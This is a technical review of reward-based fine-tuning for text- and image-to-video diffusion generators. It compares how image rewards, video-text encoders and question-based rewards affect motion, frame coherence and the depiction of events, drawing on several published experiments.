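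Here $R$ is the finished clip's reward and $x_t$ is the partly denoised clip at noise level $t$. Computing the whole sum requires keeping the network's intermediate results from every step in memory. Truncated back-propagation avoids this by treating the network's outputs before the last $K$ steps as constants, although the generator still runs all its steps. In most of VADER's experiments, $K$ was 1.

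VADER also saves memory by decoding and scoring only a random subset of frames. If it used four frames of a 16-frame clip, it would do a quarter of the decoding and scoring, and the gradient would on average be the same as with all 16. Yuan and colleagues sampled frames partly to protect motion, and sampling may have protected motion in VADER too.

The first experiments used mainly 50 prompts about actions for training, and prompts such as a bear playing chess for testing. The image-to-video experiments used pictures of Labradors for training and pictures of Maltese dogs for testing.

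| Reward optimised | Base model | DDPO | DPO | VADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score, text-to-video | 4.49 | 4.52 | 4.41 | 7.12 |
| HPS score, text-to-video | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| LAION aesthetic score, image-to-video | 4.96 | not run | not run | 7.64 |
| Action classifier's probability, training prompts only | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.79 |

Each row again reports the score that VADER optimised. The aesthetic score rose a lot for a scale from 1 to 10, and nearly all of the gain carried over from training prompts to test prompts. A general change of style could easily achieve that, because the LAION predictor does not take the prompt as input. Prabhudesai and colleagues observe that aesthetic fine-tuning made the clips more artistic.

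The image-to-video result fits this reading. A generator that starts from a photograph of a Maltese dog has little freedom over subject or composition, yet its aesthetic score rose by 2.68 points, about as much as in text-to-video. The clips probably gained those points by departing from the look of the input picture. The paper doesn't report a similarity score between clip and picture, which would have tested this.

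Human judgements are again the better evidence. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared ModelScope with a version fine-tuned with VADER on HPS, giving 100 responses to each question. The fine-tuned version won 79% to 21% on fidelity (described in the question as video quality) and 61% to 39% on match to the text. If the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the text result runs from about 51% to 71%, so that gain could be small.

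Both studies thus found a clear preference on quality and a weaker one on how well the videos matched the text. Many of the improvements that Prabhudesai and colleagues illustrate are also visible in a paused frame. For example, a raccoon now holds the snowball from the prompt, a fox wears its hat, and a dog's paw looks less like a human hand.

### Two rewards that score several frames together

Prabhudesai and colleagues also tried two models that take several frames at once. They expected that scoring a whole clip against its text would allow more movement, because individual frames could depart from the description. Neither is a video reward in the sense used here, because neither learned from human judgements of videos.

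The first was VideoMAE, a network trained to recognise actions in videos. The reward was the probability that VideoMAE gave to the action named in the prompt, and fine-tuning raised it from 0.14 to 0.79. In the paper's example, "a person eating donuts", VideoMAE had often misclassified the base model's clips as baking cookies. After fine-tuning, the face was more prominent and the donuts had colourful sprinkles, which made the two classes easier to tell apart.

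The sprinkles make the food easier to recognise, but they don't show whether the eating motion improved. A reward network that receives every frame can still rely on objects and colours rather than movement if these are enough to identify the action. Training a generator on such a network will then improve the objects and colours first.

Prabhudesai and colleagues used V-JEPA as the reward for triple-length clips made with Stable Video Diffusion. V-JEPA learns to predict the features of hidden parts of a video from the rest, and the reward was higher when its predictions were more accurate. Errors accumulated in the base model's clips, where a teddy bear lost its shape and a rocket became corrupted. In the examples shown, fine-tuning with this reward removed these faults.

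This is the only reward in the two experiments that directly measures whether frames fit together. However, it could favor clips in which little happens, because they are usually easy to predict. The examples show better coherence, but without a measure of movement, it is unclear whether some of that improvement came from reduced motion.

### Why the two teams may have disagreed

Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that pretraining kept their generators from producing identical or incoherent frames. Yuan and colleagues also began with a pretrained generator and used LoRA, yet saw the motion deteriorate. The designs differed in several ways:

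| | InstructVideo | VADER |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | ModelScopeT2V | VideoCrafter2, Open-Sora 1.2, ModelScope, Stable Video Diffusion |
| Start of a text-to-video training clip | Real video mixed with noise | Pure noise |
| Frames scored | One from each of four segments | Random subset |
| Weights on frames | Concentrated in the middle | Equal |
| Gradient | Last step | Last step in most runs |
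| LoRA rank | 4 | 8 and 16 in released VideoCrafter2 versions |
| Training | 20,000 steps on four A100 graphics cards | About 12 hours on two A6000 graphics cards |

The LoRA ranks come from the code that Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues released as *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradient*. A higher rank lets training change the generator more freely, so this difference would make damage more likely in VADER.

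Better generators could explain part of the disagreement. VideoCrafter2 and Open-Sora were newer than ModelScope and may already have produced better motion. However, VADER also worked on ModelScope, the generator used in the human comparison.

Sparse scoring is another possible explanation, because Yuan and colleagues saw discontinuous motion when they scored frames densely, which VADER does not do by default. But VADER samples frames and weights them equally, so it closely resembles the version of InstructVideo that produced twitching and jitter. If equal weights alone caused these problems, VADER should have had them too.

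VADER's training was shorter, and might have ended before any damage appeared. But its reported HPS gain was 0.08, nearly four times InstructVideo's. The two gains may not be on the same scale, because Prabhudesai and colleagues used both HPSv2 and its successor, HPSv2.1. Even so, these figures are no evidence that VADER avoided damage by optimising only lightly.

The simplest explanation may be that the teams were looking for different things. Prabhudesai and colleagues ruled out a drastic failure, in which the frames become identical or stop fitting together. Yuan and colleagues described subtler faults and illustrated them with clips from versions that lacked one of the two remedies. A clip with slight colour jitter, or with half its former movement, would fail by their standard but might pass by VADER's. Prabhudesai and colleagues give no measurement of coherence or movement to support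 their statement, so moderate damage remains possible.

### Motion went unmeasured

Neither paper's main tables report the amount of movement. The closest figure is in Yuan and colleagues' supplement, which reports temporal consistency, a score for how similar neighbouring frames are. It rose from 0.9395 for the base model to 0.9848 after fine-tuning. A still clip scores 1, so fine-tuning closed three quarters of the gap between the base model's score and a still clip's. Both less flicker and less movement would raise the score.

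In the same table, between 17,000 and 20,000 training steps, the HPSv2 score rose from 0.2675 to 0.2707 and consistency from 0.9780 to 0.9848, while CLIPSIM, which measures how well a video matches its text, fell from 0.3020 to 0.2998. Yuan and colleagues conclude that CLIPSIM doesn't track human preference, but the drop could also be an early sign of over-optimisation. Raters could have compared the two versions to decide between these explanations. Measuring optical flow, the pixel displacement used to calculate dynamic degree, would have shown whether the clips were losing motion.

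The better text match that both teams reported doesn't rule out a loss of motion either. When Li, Gao and colleagues adjusted the latents of edited videos to raise their composite score, movement fell by 55% while a CLIP measure of text match improved. That score included temporal terms that favour stillness, so the 55% figure can't be applied to HPSv2.

*OnlineVPO* (2024) later supplied some of the missing measurements. It fine-tuned a video generator on several image rewards, using the rewards to rank newly generated clips, and scored the results on separate dimensions. The gains were mostly in image quality and aesthetic quality, while dynamic degree and temporal consistency improved only marginally. In that set-up, the image rewards did little for movement but didn't suppress it.

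## What happens to motion and to coherence between frames?

Later experiments measured motion and coherence more directly. Their results are easier to interpret if we separate three faults, since a reward can cause any one of them without the others. If a prompt asks for a running dog and the dog only trots, the clip has too little motion. If the dog runs at full speed but its paws slide over the ground, the motion is bad. If its coat changes from brown to grey, the clip is less coherent. In InstructVideo, the twitching shapes were bad motion and the jittering colours were a loss of coherence.

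Dynamic degree measures the amount of motion, and VBench's consistency and flicker scores measure coherence. No VBench score directly measures whether motion looks natural, so most evidence about that comes from human raters.

### Rewarding one frame or many

Zhang and colleagues trained an autoregressive generator, which makes a video in short chunks, each building on the ones before. They started from Wan2.1-1.3B, which generates all the frames of a clip together. They ran that model 1,400 times, recorded how each clip developed from noise, and trained the new generator to predict the finished clip from the intermediate stages. The new generator's videos had consistent movement but little texture, and its VBench total was only 68.77. They then fine-tuned it using ImageReward to score only the last frame of each video.

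This raised the total to 84.92, compared with 84.31 for Self Forcing, a generator of the same size that learned to match the output of a Wan2.1 model. The separate scores are more informative than the totals:

| VBench measure | Self Forcing | Last-frame ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | 72.22 | 81.94 |
| Subject consistency | 95.32 | 96.15 |
| Background consistency | 96.30 | 95.83 |
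| Temporal flickering (higher means less flicker) | 99.05 | 97.88 |
| Motion smoothness | 98.35 | 97.99 |
| Aesthetic quality | 65.75 | 70.51 |

The generator trained on ImageReward made more dynamic clips. Their subjects were slightly steadier from frame to frame, but their backgrounds were slightly less steady and they flickered more. The flicker score depends on how much consecutive frames differ, so the extra movement may explain some of the worse score. Zhang and colleagues also report occasional inconsistencies in their videos.

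We can't attribute the extra movement to ImageReward, because the two generators' training also differs in other ways. Zhang and colleagues noticed that dynamic degree tends to fall as a generator learns to match its teacher's output, and their method skips the long matching stage that Self Forcing uses. They don't report their generator's dynamic degree before the reward stage, so we can't tell whether the last-frame reward raised motion, preserved it or reduced it a little.

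The comparison between last-frame and random-frame rewards is more useful, because it keeps the generator and the reward the same. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded randomly chosen frames instead of the last frame, the motion degree fell by more than ten points. If this measure is VBench's dynamic degree, the random-frame version scored below 72, close to Self Forcing. They describe the change as a degradation in motion quality, but the figure they give measures the amount of motion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining motion looked worse or the frames became less coherent.

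Their explanation that ImageReward doesn't account for continuity between frames is a conjecture. Their suggestion that the last frame preserves motion because it comes at the end of the generation process is also a conjecture.

A simple model shows how rewarding many frames could reduce motion. Treat each frame $f_k$ as a point, and suppose the reward is highest at one ideal picture $m$ for the prompt and falls with the squared distance from it. Each update then moves every frame a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards $m$:

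$$f_k \leftarrow f_k+\eta\,(m-f_k)$$

Subtracting the update for one frame from the update for another gives

$$f_j-f_k \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,(f_j-f_k)$$

so the difference between any two frames shrinks, wherever the ideal picture lies. With $\eta=0.1$, ten updates leave 35% of the original difference. Now suppose that only the last frame $f_T$ receives a score, and that the generator's shared weights apply its correction equally to every frame. Each frame moves by $\eta(m-f_T)$, and the differences between frames don't change. The clip improves as a whole and keeps its movement.

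Many good pictures fit a real prompt, and a generator won't correct every frame equally, so this can be at most part of the explanation. Rewarding one fixed frame from the middle would test it. Motion should be preserved about as well as when the last frame is rewarded if the number of rewarded frames is what matters, but it should fall if what matters is that the frame comes last.

A second test, which needs no training, would be to generate many clips for each prompt with the unrewarded generator and compare each clip's mean ImageReward score with its optical flow. If clips with less motion score higher, ImageReward penalises motion in this generator's output. If there is no relationship, the fall in motion probably comes from how training uses the scores.

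Finally, researchers could replace ImageReward with a model that scores several frames together. If motion still fell, scoring frames separately couldn't fully explain the drop. A later experiment on a different generator made nearly this comparison.

### Motion loss with fixed weights

Pu and Kong (2026), in *NoisEasier*, used rewards to adjust the noise from which a generator makes a clip, without changing the generator's weights. Their main experiments used T2V-Turbo, a fast generator that needs only four denoising steps. At each step it predicts the finished clip $\hat z_0$ and mixes in fresh noise $\varepsilon_t$ to prepare for the next step:

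$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\varepsilon_t$$

The result therefore depends on the noise at the start and on the noise that enters between steps. Pu and Kong optimised both, separately for each clip:

1. They drew all the noise at random and generated the clip.
2. They scored the clip with one or more reward models.
3. They back-propagated the score's gradient through all four steps to the noise.
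4. They changed the noise slightly in the direction that raised the score, and repeated the process 25 times.

This method took about 45 seconds per clip on one workstation graphics card with the smaller version of T2V-Turbo. The gradient's path matters for motion because the coarse structure and much of the movement take shape at the start of generation. The gradient reached that stage in this method, whereas in VADER and InstructVideo it mostly passed through the last denoising step, which refines detail.

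The table shows the VBench results of optimising each reward separately and in combination. ViCLIP, a model trained on videos and their descriptions, measures how well a clip of eight frames matches the prompt. It scores the frames together, but it isn't a preference reward.

| Reward optimised | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | Multiple objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.83 | 95.51 | 54.50 |
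| HPSv2 | 54.72 | 95.19 | 64.66 |
| ImageReward | 61.11 | 95.36 | 73.78 |
| HPSv2 and ImageReward | 55.28 | 95.53 | 74.02 |
| ViCLIP | 63.89 | 94.98 | 68.05 |
| HPSv2, ImageReward and ViCLIP | 59.44 | 95.30 | 74.09 |
| Motion term only | 85.56 | 95.59 | 47.68 |
| All four | 73.33 | 95.38 | 75.82 |

HPSv2 cut dynamic degree by 16 points, and ImageReward cut it by almost 10. Both improved the multiple-objects score, which measures whether the objects in the prompt appear together. Pu and Kong caution that dynamic degree is noisy, since a small change in movement can push a clip across the threshold between static and dynamic. The published figures are all consistent with a test of 360 clips. If that was the number tested, the number of dynamic clips fell by 58 with HPSv2, 35 with ImageReward and 25 with ViCLIP. If the clips were independent, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the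 HPSv2 result, but it might produce the ViCLIP result.

The ViCLIP result is still evidence that scoring frames separately is not the only reason motion falls. Like VADER's action classifier, ViCLIP may rely mainly on which objects are present, and these may be clearer in a clip with little motion.

Motion decreased in these results. The ablation includes no consistency or flicker scores, so it can't show whether coherence changed. Smoothness should normally rise when less happens in a clip, yet it fell by 0.32 points with HPSv2. That might mean the remaining motion was a little worse, but the drop is too small to settle this, and there are no human ratings of motion.

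### What fixed weights rule out

Optimising for a reward can reduce motion without damaging the weights that link frames. In Pu and Kong's experiment, the generator was frozen, so it could already make calmer clips, and the optimiser found noise that produced them. Damage to those weights is still one possible explanation for motion loss after reward fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues had a similar result in video editing. They optimised the starting noise of each clip in two stages. For 40 steps they matched the appearance of a reference edit, and for another 80 they gave no further credit for appearance, so only the temporal part of the score could improve. This produced the 55% fall in movement. The cause is fairly clear, because the temporal terms reward similarity between frames and so favour stillness. HPSv2 and ImageReward contain no such terms, so their effect on T2V-Turbo needs another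 explanation.

There seem to be two main explanations for the loss of motion. The rewards may give higher scores to frames from calmer clips, perhaps because those frames are sharper or show all the objects at once. Alternatively, improving every frame towards the same prompt may make the frames more alike, as in the simple model above. Both effects could occur without any change to the weights, and also during ordinary fine-tuning. ImageReward reduced motion by about ten points in both Zhang and colleagues' training and Pu and Kong's noise optimisation. The match may be a coincidence, but because the two procedures are so different, it at least suggests that the reward itself contributes.

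The adjusted noise is a possible complication, because the generator might respond to unusual noise with less movement, whatever the reward. At the learning rate Pu and Kong used, 25 updates would typically move each noise value by no more than about a quarter of its standard deviation. Each change is small, but coordinated changes across thousands of values can produce noise that the generator would almost never receive by chance. T2V-Turbo's developers had also used rewards to train it, so its frozen weights already reflected some reward optimisation.

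Researchers could avoid unusual noise by generating many ordinary clips per prompt and keeping the one with the highest HPSv2 score. A fall in motion would then show that HPSv2 gives calmer clips higher scores among the generator's normal outputs. Pu and Kong tried selection, but only with their combined reward, which includes a term for motion, and dynamic degree rose from 70.83 to 79.44. In *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2026), 25.5% of image-to-video clips chosen by a perceptual quality score had noticeable motion, compared with 23.0% without selection and 44.9% when clips were chosen by how well they matched the prompt. The quality score was not one of the image preference rewards, so the test for HPSv2 and ImageReward is still missing.

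Selection with Li and colleagues' composite score suggests that even that test could miss a weak bias toward stillness. Selection is limited to the differences between a few samples, while a gradient can keep pushing the generator in the same direction.

An image reward doesn't always reduce motion. HPSv3 pushed LongCat-Video towards static clips, according to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, but in *Golden Anchor for Video Generation* (2026) the change in dynamic degree under image supervision ranged from −4.20% on LTX-Video to +32.35% on Kling v3 Pro. The effect on motion depends on the generator and the optimisation method as well as the reward.

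### Paying the generator to move

Pu and Kong countered the loss with a term computed from optical flow. Let $F_t$ be the flow from frame $t$ to the next frame, and $\bar f_t$ its average over all pixels. The term is

$$R_{\text{mo}}=\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|F_t-\bar f_t\|_1\Big)+\lambda\Big[1-\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-2}\|F_{t+1}-F_t\|_1\Big)\Big]$$

with $\lambda=0.5$. The first part rewards movement within the scene. Subtracting the average flow removes any motion that all the pixels share, so the generator can't earn this part by sliding the whole picture sideways. The second part rewards flow that changes little from one frame to the next.

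A frozen clip has no flow, so it scores 0 on the first part and 0.5 on the second. Strong, steady movement can bring the total close to 1.5. Violent, erratic movement can score almost 1 on the first part and 0 on the second, which is still a higher total than a frozen clip gets. The term thus rewards more motion more strongly than it penalizes erratic motion.

On its own, the motion term raised dynamic degree to 85.56 but lowered the multiple-objects score from 54.50 to 47.68. Adding it to the other three rewards raised dynamic degree from 59.44 to 73.33, slightly above the unoptimised generator's score, and kept the gain in the multiple-objects score. The balance depended on the reward weights. In the full method, which also trains against deliberately wrong prompts, dynamic degree fell to 65.00 when HPSv2 and ViCLIP were weighted five times as heavily as ImageReward and the motion term.

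More motion can also mean less coherence. In an ablation in *Stream4D*, removing the reward for a consistent three-dimensional reconstruction produced the most motion, but coherence collapsed. Dynamic degree would have measured the increase in motion but not the loss of coherence.

Pu and Kong also fine-tuned T2V-Turbo's weights on the same rewards, and this didn't reduce motion compared with their full noise-optimisation method. Dynamic degree rose to 74.72, compared with 71.39 for noise optimisation, and smoothness rose to 98.65, compared with 95.29. They trained on VBench's own prompts, so the gains may not extend to new prompts.

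### Rewarding resemblance to the input picture

In image-to-video generation, coherence also means that the clip should keep the look of the picture the user supplied. Aoshima, Shinohara and Park (2025), in *Video Consistency Distance*, found that fine-tuning on the LAION aesthetic predictor, HPS or PickScore made frames depart drastically from that picture. In one example, the aesthetic predictor changed the whole style of a clip of a woman playing guitar. They showed this only in a few examples and left these rewards out of their measured comparison. The examples fit VADER's large aesthetic gain on pictures of Maltese dogs. A clip can depart from its input picture and still be coherent from then on, if it adopts a new style in the second frame and keeps it.

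Their alternative directly rewards resemblance to the input picture. It has to penalise changes in the dog's coat but not the dog's movement. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would penalise both, so they compared them using a representation that depends less on position.

Aoshima and colleagues first passed the input picture $x_1$ and a generated frame $x_i$ through the early layers of VGG19, an image recognition network, to obtain maps of features such as edges and textures. They then used a Fourier transform to express each map as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its offset). If a pattern shifts sideways and wraps around at the edge, the phases change but the amplitudes don't. They used the amplitudes mainly to preserve overall properties such as colour and lighting, and the phases to preserve local shapes and edges.

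They then compared the two collections of values with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one collection would have to move to become the other. For single numbers, we can sort both lists and average the differences. The lists 1, 2, 6 and 6, 1, 2 differ by 3.33 on average when compared position by position, but their Wasserstein distance is zero. This gives objects further freedom to move. The full measure is

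$$\mathrm{VCD}(x_1,x_i)=\frac{N-i+1}{N}\Big[W(A_1,A_i)+W(P_1,P_i)\Big]$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, $A$ and $P$ are the amplitudes and phases, and $N$ is the number of frames. Training makes this distance as small as possible. In a clip of 51 frames, the weight in front falls from 0.98 for the second frame to 0.02 for the last, so later frames can differ more from the input.

These choices reduce the pressure towards stillness but do not remove it, because the distance is still zero, its lowest possible value, when every frame repeats the input picture. The measure also never compares neighbouring generated frames, so it affects flicker between them only indirectly.

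Aoshima and colleagues fine-tuned Open-Sora and Wan2.1-1.3B with the new distance on 100 examples. They compared the results with those from V-JEPA, the reward Prabhudesai and colleagues had used to improve coherence. All figures are percentages from VBench's image-to-video benchmark.

| Measure | Open-Sora | With V-JEPA | With VCD | Wan | With V-JEPA | With VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's similarity to input | 94.25 | 92.81 | 95.22 | 97.94 | 97.93 | 98.20 |
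| Subject consistency | 96.27 | 93.83 | 97.94 | 96.40 | 96.39 | 97.12 |
| Temporal flickering (higher means less flicker) | 98.98 | 98.48 | 99.21 | 97.90 | 97.88 | 98.18 |
| Dynamic degree | 26.59 | 29.92 | 17.56 | 43.82 | 44.47 | 39.27 |
| Camera motion as requested | 33.79 | 35.36 | 24.64 | 22.28 | 22.18 | 20.31 |

The new distance improved every coherence score in the table and reduced motion on both generators. On Open-Sora, the share of dynamic clips fell by about a third. Fewer clips followed the camera movement in their prompts, so some of the lost motion was what the user had requested. Clips with less motion automatically get higher consistency scores, so we can't tell from these scores whether coherence really improved.

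V-JEPA had almost the opposite effect on Open-Sora, lowering coherence and slightly increasing motion, and it hardly changed Wan. Its possible bias towards uneventful clips didn't appear in these results.

Human ratings give better evidence that the coherence gain was real. Fifteen people compared clips from the two original generators with clips from the versions trained on the new distance, using three sets of images. They judged the fine-tuned version more faithful to the input picture in 19% to 33% of judgements and the original in 3% to 9%, and called the rest ties. On how natural the motion looked, 65% to 87% of judgements were ties, and the fine-tuned version led in all six comparisons, though sometimes narrowly. The fine-tuned versions produced less motion, but there was no sign that it looked less natural. However, the raters judged naturalness without regard to the prompt, and a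 clip with little motion has fewer chances to look unnatural.

In two of the team's variants, the coherence reward suppressed nearly all motion. When they compared the frequency values position by position instead of with the Wasserstein distance, Open-Sora's dynamic degree fell to 0.00%. When they kept the Wasserstein distance but skipped the Fourier transform, it fell to 2.11%. Fine-tuning can therefore make a generator produce nearly still clips even if it produced moving ones after pretraining.

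Both variants kept the declining weight on later frames, which Aoshima and colleagues had added to prevent still clips. That weight is therefore not enough to preserve motion, and it may not help at all. When they scored Open-Sora with VideoScore, a model trained on human ratings of videos, the dynamic score was 2.69 with the declining weight, 2.78 without it, and 2.73 for the original generator. The weight did improve VideoScore's ratings of visual quality and temporal consistency, which may be its main benefit.

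## Do image rewards keep a video faithful to a prompt that describes change?

After reward fine-tuning, a generator can still produce clips with motion but show the wrong events. For the prompt "a candle burns down and goes out", a faithful clip starts with a tall lit candle, shows it shrinking, and ends with a dark wick, so no single frame can show the whole sequence.

The frame that best fits the whole prompt is probably a melted stub with a tiny flame and a curl of smoke, because it hints at both the burning and the ending. This preference is sensible for a still image, since an annotator choosing a single picture might well pick that one. The preference becomes a problem when a per-frame reward applies the same standard to every frame of a video. The scores in this table are invented to show the effect.

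| Clip | Invented frame scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Candle burns down and goes out | 0.22, 0.25, 0.29, 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Same frames in reverse | 0.24, 0.29, 0.25, 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Candle burns down but stays lit | 0.22, 0.25, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Smoking stub, held still | 0.29, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.29 |

The faithful clip scores below the still one. It also scores below the clip in which the candle never goes out, because that clip has a second frame of the stub in place of the lower-scoring dark wick. The faithful clip would tie with the reversed clip whatever the frames scored, but the order of the others depends on the assumption that the stub scores highest. Researchers could check that assumption by running HPSv2 or ImageReward on frames from a film of a real candle.

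Training on such a reward could reduce the change the prompt describes. In the earlier simple model of training, ten updates leave 35% of the difference between frames, so a candle that should burn from 20 cm to 2 cm would shrink by about 6 cm over the clip instead of 18. Scoring only the best frames, as the LongCat team did, would avoid penalizing the early frames, when the candle is tall, but it would still ignore the order of the frames.

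### Prompts that every frame can satisfy

The prompt "A red candle on a table" causes none of these problems, because every frame of a good clip can show the candle, its colour and the table. The average therefore rises with the number of frames that get them right. Annotators made a similar judgment when they compared still images.

The evidence for transfer is correspondingly good here. In Pu and Kong's experiment, ImageReward raised T2V-Turbo's multiple-objects score by 19 points. Raters also preferred clips from InstructVideo and VADER for how well they matched the text, but the margins were modest, and neither study separated objects from actions.

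A prompt that names an action can fall into either group. An image reward can recognise "a person eating donuts" from a mouth and a donut, and many frames of a good clip will show both. *InstrAct* (2026), a paper on instructional videos, cites earlier work that found image-text models tend to identify verbs from the objects that appear with them. A reward that works this way can't distinguish a candle going out from one being lit, since both involve a candle, a wick and some smoke.

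### What a video-text encoder adds

A video-text encoder such as ViCLIP can instead score the whole clip against the prompt. It turns several frames into one vector and the text into another, and the score is the similarity between the two. If the prompt describes a candle burning down, an early frame of the tall candle then doesn't have to match the whole prompt. The score can also, in principle, depend on the order of the frames.

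Such encoders usually learn from videos with captions, through a contrastive loss. For clip $v_i$ with caption $c_i$, in a batch of other captions $c_j$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(v_i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(v_i,c_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates right captions from wrong ones. The loss falls when the clip matches its own caption better than the others. But the other captions describe other clips, which usually contain different things. If the alternatives are about a football match and a bowl of soup, the encoder only has to recognise the candle. It rarely has to choose between "the candle goes out" and "the candle lights up".

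Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *T2V-Turbo*, introduced a video-text encoder as a reward because image rewards can't assess motion and transitions. They were training a fast generator to imitate a slower one, and added two rewards to the imitation loss $L_{\text{CD}}$:

$$L=L_{\text{CD}}-\beta_{\text{img}}J_{\text{img}}-\beta_{\text{vid}}J_{\text{vid}}$$

The image reward $J_{\text{img}}$ is the sum of HPSv2.1 scores over six random frames, and the video reward $J_{\text{vid}}$ is the video-text score. The version based on ModelScope used ViCLIP as the video-text encoder and gave the rewards weights of 2 and 3, respectively. Compared with the same kind of fast generator trained without rewards, it raised the multiple-objects score from 24.85 to 58.63 and the score for showing the right type of object from 83.18 to 93.34. Both gains concern objects, and they don't show what ViCLIP contributed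 because the two rewards were used together. None of VBench's 16 measures checks whether events happen in the right order.

*Free$^2$Guide* (2024) tested ViCLIP separately, using it to guide LaVie during video generation. ViCLIP was not clearly better overall than image-based guidance. It improved dynamic degree and a measure of overall match to the text, but that measure uses ViCLIP. It did worse than CLIP on multiple objects and spatial relationships, which the paper attributes to the smaller supply of captioned videos.

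The follow-up *T2V-Turbo-v2* (2024) has more direct evidence on events. HPSv2.1 alone brought minimal improvement with the new training data, so the developers added CLIP and InternVideo2, another video-text encoder. They also measured whether the right object performs each action and whether attributes change as described. Both scores improved when they added motion guidance, which steers the denoising process towards richer motion. Because that guidance isn't a reward, the gain doesn't show that the encoders helped the generator depict events.

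### Reversed and shuffled clips

If a video-text encoder can't tell a clip from its reversal, training on its score can't teach a generator which way an event should run. *Paxion* (Wang, Blume et al., 2023) tested three video-language models on this. In one task, each model had to score the original clip higher than its reversal for a given caption. In the other, it had to choose between a clip's true caption and one with the opposite verb, such as a book "falling" or "rising". Chance accuracy is 50% on both tasks. The clips came from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos, and Something-Something v2 (SSv2), which shows people handling objects.

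| Model | Reversal, Ego4D | Reversal, SSv2 | Opposite verb, Ego4D | Opposite verb, SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 46.2% | 48.3% | 58.8% | 51.8% |
| CLIP-ViP | 55.0% | 53.6% | 49.3% | 70.2% |
| Singularity-temporal | 50.1% | 49.6% | 47.0% | 48.9% |
| People | 78.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |

The models did much better when the wrong caption named a different object, so unfamiliar footage can't explain the failures. *SViTT* (2023) reports a similar result from shuffling frames. Singularity's accuracy at matching text to SSv2 clips fell only from 66.6% to 66.3%. The accuracy of one version of SViTT's own model fell further, from 69.3% to 65.8%, so that version made some use of frame order.

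These models are old, and ViCLIP wasn't among them. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, tested ViCLIP's internal features on 1,200 SSv2 clips and their reversals. They first looked for a direction in the features that separates forward from reversed clips across the dataset. This direction classified new clips with 49.7% accuracy, no better than chance. A linear classifier trained on ViCLIP's features reached 56.9%, compared with 80.8% for V-JEPA, which learns without text. Even SigLIP, an image encoder that processes each frame separately, reached 65.3%, because the classifier had access to each frame's position in the clip.

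ViCLIP therefore seems to keep little information about the direction of time, even though it processes frames together. The test didn't check whether ViCLIP's caption match score, which a generator would receive in training, differs between the forward and reversed clips. A more complex classifier might also find more information about direction in ViCLIP's features.

This weakness comes partly from training and isn't inevitable. Wang and colleagues added a small module to each frozen model and trained it using reversed clips and captions with the opposite verb as wrong answers. InternVideo's accuracy on reversed SSv2 clips rose to 87.4%, close to human accuracy, compared with 71.0% when the module was trained on the usual contrastive loss alone. CLIP-ViP reached only 66.0%. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) adapted a model for searching videos by text, and about 77%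 of its gain on two tests depended on the order of the frames. Encoders like these would be better candidates for the candle prompt, but no published experiment seems to use one as a reward for a generator.

### Turning the prompt into questions

*Diffusion-DRF* replaces the single match score with questions for a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images and video. It needs no preference data, because the questions come from the captions of real videos:

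1. A language model breaks a caption into parts such as the setting, objects, colours, positions, and movement of objects and camera.
2. It turns these into yes/no questions about the match to the text, with further questions about physics and visual quality.
3. The generator makes a clip from the caption, and a frozen vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives ten of its frames. For the physics and quality questions, it also receives ten frames of the real video.
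4. Training raises the probability that the frozen model gives the reference answers, each of which includes a short explanation.

For question $q_i$ and reference answer $y_i$, made up of tokens $y_i^{(t)}$ (words or parts of words), the loss on the text questions is

$$-\sum_i\sum_t \log p\big(y_i^{(t)}\mid v,q_i,y_i^{(<t)}\big)$$

When the model is asked whether the candle goes out, the word "yes" adds 1.61 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if the probability is 0.8. The gradient goes back through the frames and the last four denoising steps to the generator's weights.

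A clip of an unchanging candle stub should fail a question about whether the candle burns down, so this reward can penalise a missing event. It handles order less well, because the template for breaking down captions has an entry for how objects move but none for the sequence of events. The text question also accepts a clip that "largely matches" the description, so a candle that burns down but stays lit might pass. The physics question lists time reversal as a defect, but this only helps if the model detects it.

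The paper fine-tuned Wan2.1-1.3B with several rewards and tested the resulting models on VBench-2.0, a newer version of VBench. The most relevant score for the candle prompt is dynamic attribute, which covers properties that change during a clip. Another score, motion rationality, covers whether movements make sense.

| Reward | Dynamic attribute | Motion rationality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
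| None | 37.00 | 37.36 | 52.99 |
| PickScore | 39.19 | 36.78 | 49.62 |
| VideoAlign, a video reward | 41.76 | 37.93 | 53.55 |
| One question, "Does this video match the prompt?" | 36.63 | 36.21 | 53.70 |
| Diffusion-DRF, all questions | 42.86 | 40.23 | 55.38 |

Breaking the prompt into separate questions seems to help with change, since using a single question left the dynamic attribute score about where it started. But the differences are small. The dynamic attribute scores are consistent with a test of 273 clips, of which the base model would have passed 101, PickScore 107, VideoAlign 114 and Diffusion-DRF 117. If the clips were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Diffusion-DRF and the base model about one time in six. The paper also reports each method's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate gains.

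The dynamic attribute score rose slightly with PickScore, although the candle argument predicts that an image reward should discourage change. Six clips are too few to show that PickScore helps, but there is no sign of the predicted harm. The candle argument therefore identifies a fault in the reward, but this experiment doesn't show that the fault affects trained generators.

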